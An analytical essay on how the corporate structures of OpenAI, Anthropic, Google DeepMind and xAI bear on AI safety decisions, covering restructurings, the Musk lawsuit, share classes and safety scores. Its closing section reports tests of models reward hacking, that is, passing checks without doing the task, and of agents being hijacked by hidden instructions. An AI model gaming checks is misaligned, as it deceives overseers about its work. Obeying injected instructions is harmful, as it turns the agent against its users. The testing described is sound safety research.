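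In its argument, OpenAI also assumes that it must build the most advanced models itself. Its Charter allows it to fulfil its mission by helping others, which might cost far less. The best reply to this objection is also in the Charter, which says that OpenAI has to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI turns out, and that policy and safety advocacy would not be enough. How much money the mission needs therefore depends on how much good a laboratory could do without its own leading model, and neither side offered much evidence on that.

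Investors soon accepted nonprofit control. On 5 May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge but the caps would be removed. The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025) reported Altman's statement that the Japanese investor SoftBank had reaffirmed its commitment of up to $30 billion. PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* reported that, according to Altman, investors were happy to continue funding the company on these terms. Removing the caps seems to have mattered more to them than ending nonprofit control. After 2023, they may also have seen that control as less of a threat than the nonprofit's formal powers suggested.

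Altman said the caps had made sense when one project seemed likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did now that many companies were competing. Four years earlier, he had given a different reason for them, telling the journalist Ezra Klein that with such powerful systems "you do not want an incentive to maximize profit indefinitely". Competition makes investors less likely to reach a cap, but it doesn't remove the incentive to maximize profit.

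Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the letter, told Frazier that the announcement had "little impact" on the critics' concerns. They wanted the mission to come before profit, not to be balanced against it.

### The settlement of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

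The campaigners compared the outcome with the old structure and the abandoned plan. The table draws on their comparison.

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped | Ordinary shares | Ordinary shares, no cap |
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full control | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints the board; must approve safety and security decisions |
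| Directors' duty | Mission first | At best, balance mission and shareholders | Mission only on safety and security; otherwise a balance |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises enough |
| AGI reserved for the nonprofit to govern | Yes | No | No |

The two attorneys general obtained stronger safety terms than Delaware law requires of a PBC. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model that OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow.

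The attorneys general kept some oversight. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. However, the notice requirement does not let the attorney general block these changes. The Foundation's power to appoint directors comes from a special class of shares, which its board may decide to give up.

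The overlap between the two boards is a more immediate weakness. At first, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. The Foundation can dismiss the company's directors at any time, but its directors would mostly be dismissing themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because, he said, there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's dismissal of Altman is arguably a counterexample, though it lasted only a few days.

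Shareholders can also remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve-month period by a two-thirds vote, so they could punish directors who put the mission too far ahead of profit. The Foundation's own votes make this harder, but its share of the vote could shrink as the company issues more stock.

The Foundation can also gain a great deal from growth. If the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, it will receive additional shares under a warrant, a contractual right to acquire shares later. If the number of shares stayed the same, a tenfold rise would value OpenAI at about $5 trillion. The campaigners fear that this might make the Foundation favour speed when caution would serve the public better. The old structure also rewarded the nonprofit for enormous success, since it would have received all profits above the caps, but the warrant adds a deadline.

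### The first year under the new structure

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the safety committee had formally asked for two model releases to be delayed, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted. Not for Private Gain (2026) quotes him in a review of OpenAI's compliance. The testimony is good evidence that the nonprofit can affect when models come out. OpenAI has not revealed which models the committee delayed, for how long or at what cost, so the testimony doesn't show whether the committee would give up a large amount of revenue for safety.

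The committee's members work part-time. In September 2026, the campaigners found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". By then, the Foundation's stake was worth nearly $200 billion.

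The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests from 2017 to 2021. Christiano joins the safety committee and will attend the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. His appointment meets the settlement's requirement for a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board, and it gives the committee another member with the expertise to question the company's technical claims.

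### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, sued in 2024. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them breach a charitable trust. He wanted $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that he also asked the court to undo the 2025 restructuring.

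The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk, whose company xAI is a for-profit competitor of OpenAI, testified that OpenAI could not be safe because it sought a profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that he also said he had supported a for-profit arm and objected only when it overshadowed the charity.

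OpenAI's lawyers denied there was ever a binding agreement to remain purely a nonprofit, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026). Altman portrayed Musk as wanting control for himself. According to Fortune (2026), Altman said Musk once suggested that control of OpenAI might pass to his children.

The financial evidence could help either side. John Coates, a Harvard law professor, testified that the for-profit business had created around $200 billion of value for the nonprofit. The charity has done extremely well on that measure, though the signers of the open letter had argued that no sum could make up for losing control. Brockman's stake was worth about $30 billion, according to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*. That gives him a strong interest in the company's value, but it doesn't prove that he made any particular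 decision for money.

On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Any harm to him had occurred before the cut-off dates, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. It would not have ruled on the dangers of OpenAI's technology either, because the judge had told lawyers that the trial was not about AI's safety risks, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

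Musk said he would appeal to the federal Ninth Circuit court. In July 2026, International Business Times Australia still described this only as a promise. The appeal that had reached the Ninth Circuit by then came from a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

### Formal control when money and staff can leave

The board failed to keep Altman out in 2023, while the safety committee has delayed releases without resistance, perhaps because other people had less to lose from the delays. Dismissing Altman put employees' holdings and Microsoft's main AI partnership at risk, and Microsoft offered the staff a way to continue the same work under him. A short delay to a release gives few people a reason to resign. The committee's hardest test would be blocking a model that the company needed to raise its next round of funding. Staff and investors might then react as they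 did in 2023.

Employees might react differently if they had a clear explanation. In 2023 the board gave them almost no evidence to weigh against their loyalty to Altman, so the episode doesn't show that they would desert a board that had documented a serious danger. It also doesn't show how many would have stayed if they had owned no shares.

The attorneys general had more leverage over OpenAI than the 2023 board did, because their authority did not depend on whether employees stayed. The board had faced engineers who could move to Microsoft within days, but OpenAI could not easily take a charity's assets out of the reach of state law. The attorneys general's leverage was enough to preserve the nonprofit's control, though not the caps on investors' returns.

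OpenAI's history is strong evidence that the need for capital can change a developer's structure, even when its founders designed that structure to resist investors. The evidence that this made its safety decisions worse is much weaker. OpenAI started selling products to attract capital while the caps were still in place, and the critics' examples of rushed testing also date from that period. The known delays by the safety committee came to light after the caps were removed. This suggests that a cap on returns offers limited protection when a company must keep raising money from investors. It doesn't prove that uncapped shares are harmless, because OpenAI's models, competitors and oversight changed at the same time.

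## Anthropic: a mission trust and a stock market listing

The seven people who founded Anthropic in 2021 had all worked at OpenAI, and one of them, Dario Amodei, had written most of OpenAI's Charter. They wanted to raise money from investors without letting investors decide how the company handled dangerous technology. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, worried investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. TIME reported in 2024 that Israel told them it could not. He was confident partly because all of Anthropic's directors owe duties to shareholders, including those whom an independent trust selects to protect the mission. That reassured investors, but it also limits what the directors selected by the trust can do for the mission.

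Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Israel called this status "a flexibility, not a mandate", so how the company uses it depends largely on who elects the board.

### The trust before the listing

In 2023, Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees own no equity in Anthropic. The trust would gradually gain the power to elect a majority of the board. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the company's outside lawyers, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the aim was to let experts in AI and ethics choose most of the directors.

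Anthropic's executives picked the first trustees, and the trustees now elect their successors. The global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah chairs the trust, and the other members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, one of the first five trustees, left in 2024 and has since joined the OpenAI Foundation. The blogger thezvi thinks the trust now looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

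The trust took a long time to use its main power. According to TIME, it was due to choose three of the five directors by November 2024. The business ethics professor Kingston points out that its appointees became a majority only in April 2026, when it chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Another of its appointees, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. The trust's appointees had therefore been a majority for only a few weeks in the almost two years since the deadline, and the trust lost that majority by leaving a seat unfilled.

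### Five classes of shares

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus describes five classes of shares, only one of which was for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the vote on general matters | Yes |
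| F (a single share) | Founder LLC, a company that the seven founders control | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the trust's directors | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon, and a charitable fund | Almost none | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few special matters | No |

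The founders' Class F share was a late addition to the prospectus. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts and finds no founder share in the first, which left control with the trust. Each founder owns only a small part of the company, so they would need a special share to have control. Anthropic also kept outside investors' stakes small. No venture capital firm owns more than 2%, and the company told investors it wanted to stop any one of them from gaining too much influence, according to Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic’s Cap Table*.

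Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so four of the seven can direct the Class F share. If the founders cannot agree, the share votes in the same proportions as everyone else's. Its 50.1% never shrinks, even if Anthropic issues more stock. The share has no expiry date but, according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, it starts to lapse when no more than two founders or their successors remain in Founder LLC. Founders can lose their place if they leave Anthropic, die, sell too many shares or are removed for cause by the others.

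### Three directors or four

The board has seven seats. Reuters reported that the trust elects four directors, which would give it a majority, and NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* gives the same number. According to a more detailed Associated Press article carried by Boston 25 News, the trust elects three directors by itself and shareholders elect another three, with the founders holding 50.1% of the vote. The trust nominates the seventh director, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person.

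These accounts are compatible because Anthropic counts the seventh director among those the trust elects. But the trust fully controls only three seats. The Associated Press expects the founders to control the nominating committee, which would let them veto any candidate for the fourth seat.

Stock exchange rules help to explain how the founders gained this veto. Nasdaq normally requires a company's nominating committee to consist of independent directors, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one shareholder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power. According to Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?*, it is using the exemption to give a committee seat to Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister. The trust's formal power to elect most of the board therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee that can prevent the trust from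 having a majority in practice.

### If the trustees wanted a model held back

Suppose Anthropic has finished a powerful new model. The trustees want three more months of testing, while the founders, most of the staff and most shareholders want to release it now.

The trustees cannot order a delay; the directors would have to agree to one. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei either, because they can only choose directors. If the three directors whom the trust alone elects and the seventh director all vote to wait, they win four to three. The same majority could replace the chief executive if he refused to comply. The safe harbour for PBC directors would probably protect them from shareholders' lawsuits.

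If the seventh director sides with the founders, the company releases the model. The trustees could replace any of their own three directors who voted for release, but they could not remove the seventh without the nominating committee's consent. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warns that the trust may therefore be unable to remove a majority of the board. If the seventh director sided with the trust, the founders could not remove that person themselves or choose a successor whom the trust hadn't nominated. Either way, the two sides would have to agree on a replacement during the dispute. If the seat were empty, the vote could be tied, and before the listing Amodei would have had the deciding vote.

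Even if the board voted for delay, the founders could try to dissolve the trust. According to NPR, this requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees could do this together during an argument about whether a very advanced model needed more tests. NPR does not say whether the founders' own 50.1% counts towards the majority. If it does, they could dissolve the trust alone. Tallarita and thezvi both describe the founders as acting with employees, which suggests that they also need other votes.

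The requirement for unanimity is the trust's best defence. Four of the seven founders can direct the Class F share, but dissolving the trust requires all seven to agree. This protects the trust only if at least one founder disagrees with the others, and they have stayed together since leaving OpenAI. If they did dissolve the trust, Anthropic would still be a PBC whose directors must consider the mission, but nobody without a financial stake would have a special right to choose those directors.

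Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end the trust, according to Fortune (2026). Israel told TIME that Google and Amazon had no vote on this. The new rule gives every founder a veto, which prevents outside investors from abolishing the trust against the founders' wishes but does much less to stop founders who want to abolish it themselves.

Trying to dissolve the trust would also be slow and embarrassing. Anthropic would have to explain to shareholders, and so to the public, why it wanted to remove its safety overseers. Customers and regulators would probably ask what the trustees had objected to. Gadinis thinks the greater openness of a listed company could be as powerful as any of Anthropic's formal safeguards.

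But Anthropic's employees, who own a lot of stock, could also pressure the trust by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023. They may, however, be harder to mobilise against caution because many joined for the company's emphasis on safety, according to Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute.

If instead the founders and the trust both wanted to delay a model and outside shareholders wanted it released, the shareholders couldn't force the release. They would have no vote on the directors the trust chooses, and the founders could outvote them on the other three. They could sell their shares or bring a weak lawsuit.

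### Who gained from the listing

In November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its IPO and $26 billion from a private placement. According to NPR, the company was worth more than $1 trillion after its first day of trading.

Each of the seven founders had a stake worth more than $20 billion at the offering price. According to the prospectus figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each has between 241 million and 246 million Class A shares, including some stock options and shares they have yet to receive. Together they have about 1.7 billion shares, worth $141 billion at that price. That is roughly 9% of the company's $1.5 trillion valuation, but the founders control just over half of the votes on general matters.

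Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of equity. That averages about $44 million per employee if the total excludes the founders, or about $17 million for each of the other employees if it includes them. Early employees probably have far more than recent ones. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth still depends on the share price.

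The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. Anthropic has also promised at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. The fund will hold Class N shares, which do not carry a vote on most matters.

### What Anthropic told investors about risk

In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that sufficiently advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if companies develop and release it irresponsibly. Few companies have gone public with such a warning about their main product. Anthropic adds that it may fail to recognise which capabilities need restricting, that its safeguards may be inadequate and that someone may get around them.

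These warnings are weak evidence of how Anthropic will behave. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later claims that they misled investors. thezvi, who read the document closely, concluded that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company. He also noted that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI, which is one of the developments safety researchers fear most. An investor who believed both warnings would expect slowing this work to hurt Anthropic and rushing it to endanger the public.

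The warnings about profit are more useful to a cautious board. Anthropic tells investors that pursuing its mission may conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term, and may lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities. People who bought shares after reading this will find it harder to complain that a delay surprised them. But Anthropic doesn't say when it would delay a model or how much money it would give up, so the warnings are consistent with it making large sacrifices or none at all.

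Anthropic gives examples of its restraint. It has limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and it has chosen not to build image and video generators even though they could make money. Forgoing the generators is less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because Anthropic says it wanted the computing power for its research as well as for safety, and better research also produces better models to sell.

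The prospectus also warns that the trust, Founder LLC and the individual founders may have different interests from other shareholders, and that their votes do not depend on how much of the company they own, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. This will make unwanted mergers and attempts to remove directors harder.

### Shielding the founders from the market

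Anthropic presents the founders' control as an advantage. It describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and control lets them make decisions that shareholders might reject. At the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe and would stay under human control. He said the money raised would make it easier to do the right thing.

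Gadinis uses Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter to illustrate the danger that such a structure can prevent. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, in Gadinis's view they would have had a duty to accept his offer because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. A PBC's directors have no such duty, and Anthropic's founders also have enough votes to stop other shareholders from replacing the directors the founders elect.

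Control of the votes doesn't remove all market pressure, however. Tallarita points out that the share price will fall if Anthropic makes safety decisions that hurt its profits, and investors will then have reason to press the company to change course. Employees would lose savings, and competitors could lure them away more easily. Anthropic would also raise less money from any new shares it sold. It has enough cash to withstand this for a while, but it has also committed to enormous payments for computing power.

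Outside shareholders do not always push for more risk. Reuters notes that activist shareholders spent years trying to raise children's safety at the annual meetings of Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls through special shares. The company resisted them, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety. Zuckerberg's control protected Meta's management from investors who were asking for more caution, and Anthropic's Class F share could do the same for Anthropic's management.

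### The founders' own financial interest

A different kind of protection is needed if the founders themselves are tempted to take risks for money. Suppose a three-month delay would cut 2%, or $30 billion, from the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion. The seven founders would lose about $2.8 billion together, or $400 million each, and other shareholders would lose the remaining $27 billion or so. Because others would bear most of the loss, the founders would have less financial reason to avoid the delay than owners of the whole company would, which helps safety if they are cautious. But $400 million is still a large sum for one person to lose.

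The founders' charitable pledge reduces the temptation. A founder who gives away 80% of the shares would personally lose only $80 million from the delay, and charities would lose the other $320 million. The pledge should make a big difference to a founder who mainly wants to be rich, but less to one who wants to fund good causes, because a higher share price still means more money for those causes. NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, an opinion article, argues that even founders who sincerely believe in safety have a huge interest in the company's growth.

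Only the trust addresses this problem directly, because the trustees have no financial stake in the share price. Anthropic gave the 50.1% vote to the founders and required their consent to dissolve the trust. If its only aim had been to keep outside shareholders from taking control, it could have given the vote to the trust instead. The Class F share therefore protects the company against outsiders but makes it more dependent on the judgement of seven founders who each own $20 billion of its stock.

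There is a serious argument against giving the trust more power. Fried and Reiter studied what they call self-appointed mission guardians, people who can overrule investors but answer to nobody and have no money at stake. They explain in EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that such guardians may do too much as well as too little. Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, those directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. The next year, Unilever overruled the directors and gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream.

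Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the dismissal of Sam Altman, and think it may explain why Anthropic gave investors a way to remove the trust. Two failures are weak evidence about guardians in general, but the comparison is relevant to the dispute over the delayed model. If the trustees forced a delay and the founders dissolved the trust in response, the trustees would have gained a few months and lost their influence over every later model. Sensible trustees might therefore keep quiet about moderate risks and save their power for an emergency, so the right to dissolve the trust could weaken it even if nobody used that right.

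The trust and the founders have not publicly disagreed about a major safety decision. Gadinis credits their agreement with helping to delay the wider release of Mythos by several months, but adds that Anthropic believed it was ahead of its competitors at the time. The case doesn't show what the trust could do if the founders thought they were falling behind.

The founders also believe it is better for Anthropic to lead than for a less careful developer to lead. The NDTV article reports that former employees found the company's shared view of existential risk hard to challenge. Trustees without shares could check the founders' belief only if they were willing to question it, and they might need more technical expertise than the current trustees seem to have. According to thezvi, the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but he expects this to happen well after the arrival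 of the very powerful AI that the company predicts.

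## Google DeepMind and xAI: AI developers inside ordinary listed companies

Google DeepMind and xAI have no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns Google DeepMind, and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, owns xAI. Both parent companies are publicly traded, and neither caps shareholders' profits. If unusual structures make developers more careful, Google DeepMind and xAI should be less careful than OpenAI and Anthropic.

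### DeepMind's sale and its bid for independence

DeepMind started in London in 2010 to build general-purpose AI. Musk and Peter Thiel were early investors, with Thiel putting in £1.4 million. Google bought the company in January 2014 for $600 million, according to *DeepMind and Google* in 1843 magazine, and Thiel and other early investors made a 5,000% return.

DeepMind's leaders then spent years asking Google for more independence. They suggested a partial spinout or the kind of legal structure nonprofits use, as Singh recounts in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021). They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build, according to thevergetoday. Google ended the talks in April 2021 and left the review of DeepMind's work to an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives.

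DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power. Google owned the company and covered its large losses, so an independent DeepMind would have needed funding from Google or someone else. OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of its business in 2025 with the help of two attorneys general, who had authority over the nonprofit because it was a charity. DeepMind had been a private company before Google bought it, so it had no charitable mission for an official to enforce.

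### Who decides on Google's releases

On 5 August 2026, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, now runs the unit and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Authority over releases therefore appears to rest with Kavukcuoglu and, above him, Pichai. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found it unclear which body inside the company, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

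Nolan reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) that three DeepMind engineers thought the change would reduce the laboratory's independence. Google disputed this and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research. But autonomy in research does not necessarily include the power to refuse a launch.

In an ordinary company, caution that depends on one executive can end when that executive leaves. Hassabis had said he would support a pause in frontier development, but Google needed nobody's permission to move him to another job. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, would have to agree unanimously before they could dissolve its trust.

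Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left at the same time to start Discovery Loop, a PBC. He told the New York Times that the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interests. This suggests that a senior insider found a listed company confining, though he was talking about scientific discovery rather than safety, and Google will invest in the new company and provide its cloud services.

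### xAI's benefit status and its move into SpaceX

Elon Musk's xAI registered in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary business and became a benefit corporation a month later, with the stated purpose of having "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". It dropped that status in May 2024 without announcing the change. The status offers the public little protection if owners can give it up this quietly. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI kept describing itself in court as a benefit corporation until at least May 2025, in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

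xAI merged with X, the former Twitter, and then with SpaceX. It now goes by the name SpaceXAI, according to MITSMR Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. For its IPO in June 2026, SpaceX offered 555.6 million shares at $135 each to raise $75 billion, as Roytburg reported in *SpaceX reveals its share price and record valuation* (2026). The price valued the whole company at $1.77 trillion, so the public was buying only about 4% of it.

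The public also got very few votes. Class A shares, the kind on sale, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. Before the offering, Musk owned 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, which gave him 85.1% of the votes (investingLive, 2026). He expected to keep more than 82% afterwards, according to *Going Public, Staying in Command* (JBizNews, 2026). Musk can therefore elect SpaceX's directors alone, whereas Anthropic's seven founders must agree among themselves to use their 50.1%.

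This makes xAI a poor test of whether ordinary shareholders push a developer to take risks. Outside shareholders can sell their stock, which might lower the price, but they cannot replace the board. xAI's record is probably better evidence of Musk's priorities. He testified in 2026 that OpenAI could not be safe because it sought a profit, and a few weeks later xAI went public as part of SpaceX.

### Whether a rich parent takes the pressure off

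A developer with a rich parent company might find it easier to be cautious because it doesn't have to impress new investors every few months. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that leading on models was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought Google could do very well without the best model because it also has its own chips, cloud business and widely used products.

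SpaceX also has profits from another business that can cover its AI losses. Its satellite business made an adjusted profit of $7.1 billion in 2025, while its AI business lost $1.2 billion, according to Semafor. SpaceX also rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, Axios reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). It therefore earns money from AI even when customers prefer Anthropic's Claude to xAI's model, Grok.

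A parent company could change the result of the earlier release decision. In that example, an imaginary company worth $1 trillion would lose $20 billion by delaying a model to cut the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point. Suppose its parent also owned other businesses worth $4 trillion, which the catastrophe would destroy too. The delay would then protect $25 billion of the owners' money on average, instead of $5 billion, so they would choose to wait.

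But that result depends on the delay not hurting the other businesses. If a late model also cost the parent more than $5 billion in lost search advertising and cloud sales, the owners would release it. Google has reason to worry about such losses, since it declared a "code red" in late 2022 because it feared that ChatGPT would damage its search business. The parent might also survive a disaster that ruined only the laboratory. If it kept the laboratory in a separate subsidiary, limited liability could protect the parent from the victims' claims.

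Google's recent conduct gives some support to the view that a parent company adds its own pressure. At its annual conference in May 2026, Google promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June. It missed that date and another in July, and still had not released the model in early August. One engineer told Nolan they were working 60-hour weeks because "it is a race". When Hassabis stepped aside, Pichai wrote that Google had to "accelerate all this work", and Kavukcuoglu called for "velocity".

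The engineers blamed the missed deadlines on Google's neglect of coding abilities, so the delays are not evidence of caution. They are not evidence of recklessness either, because Google missed its dates instead of releasing a model that wasn't ready, and none of the four current and former employees who spoke to Nolan is reported to have said that Google skipped a safety test.

Google's contract with the Pentagon is a better test of what a rich company will give up. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, and Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, resigned over the deal. Google could easily have afforded to lose the contract. Anthropic, which has no parent company to fall back on, refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.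 The deal shows that having plenty of money was not enough to make Google refuse, but it doesn't prove that Google's leaders put money first, since they may have thought the deal was right.

A lab with a rich parent company can also lose researchers to the prospect of equity elsewhere. Employees who spoke to Nolan said some DeepMind researchers left for labs that were about to go public, hoping their shares would make them rich. Google responded with large retention and equity bonuses for some staff, which tied more of their pay to its share price.

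### What the safety scores measure

Three sets of scores allow a rough comparison between developers with different structures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written safety policies of twelve companies in December 2025, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came top with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best commitment from each of its peers would have scored 54%.

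These scores cover what companies promise, not what they do. One criterion, whether a company has a senior executive in charge of managing risk, is directly relevant to corporate structure. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail. The typical company scored zero on this criterion, so most developers had not written down even a simple internal check that requires no change of ownership.

The Future of Life Institute's index is broader. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence the institute had collected on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The table also includes scores from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

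| Developer | Structure | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Governance grade, 2026 | Risk assessment grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a mission trust | 2.64 | 2.66 | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | Controlled by a nonprofit | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary company | 1.76 | 2.01 | C- | C+ |
| Meta | Ordinary company | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | Ordinary company, now part of SpaceX | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | D- |

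The two developers with unusual structures rank first, as reformers would expect. The ranking is partly circular, because company structure is one of the indicators for governance. But the order is much the same in the other five areas, so circularity can't explain most of the result.

The differences among ordinary companies are a bigger problem for the reformers. Google DeepMind scored 0.65 points below Anthropic but 1.36 points above xAI, and it received the same grade as OpenAI in three of the six areas. The differences between Google and xAI seem to matter about twice as much as those between Google and Anthropic, and they can't include a trust or a nonprofit, because neither Google nor xAI has one.

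xAI's score almost halved in a year, although it had given up its benefit status before either assessment. The merger with SpaceX might have contributed. So might changes in the index, which gained two indicators, or xAI's failure to answer the institute's 2026 survey. The reviewers also found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

### How often the models cheat

The security company Gray Swan tests the models themselves. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, includes a test of reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a loophole to pass a check without doing the task. Gray Swan ran agents through 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the company treats cheating on minor tasks as a warning of worse behaviour when more is at stake.

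| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers with a mission written into their structure, took the top seven places in the full ranking, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. But Google did best on another of Gray Swan's tests, which measures how often attackers can take over an agent by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts only 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon. The same parent company had both a very poor result and the two best ones, so its ownership can't explain the difference.

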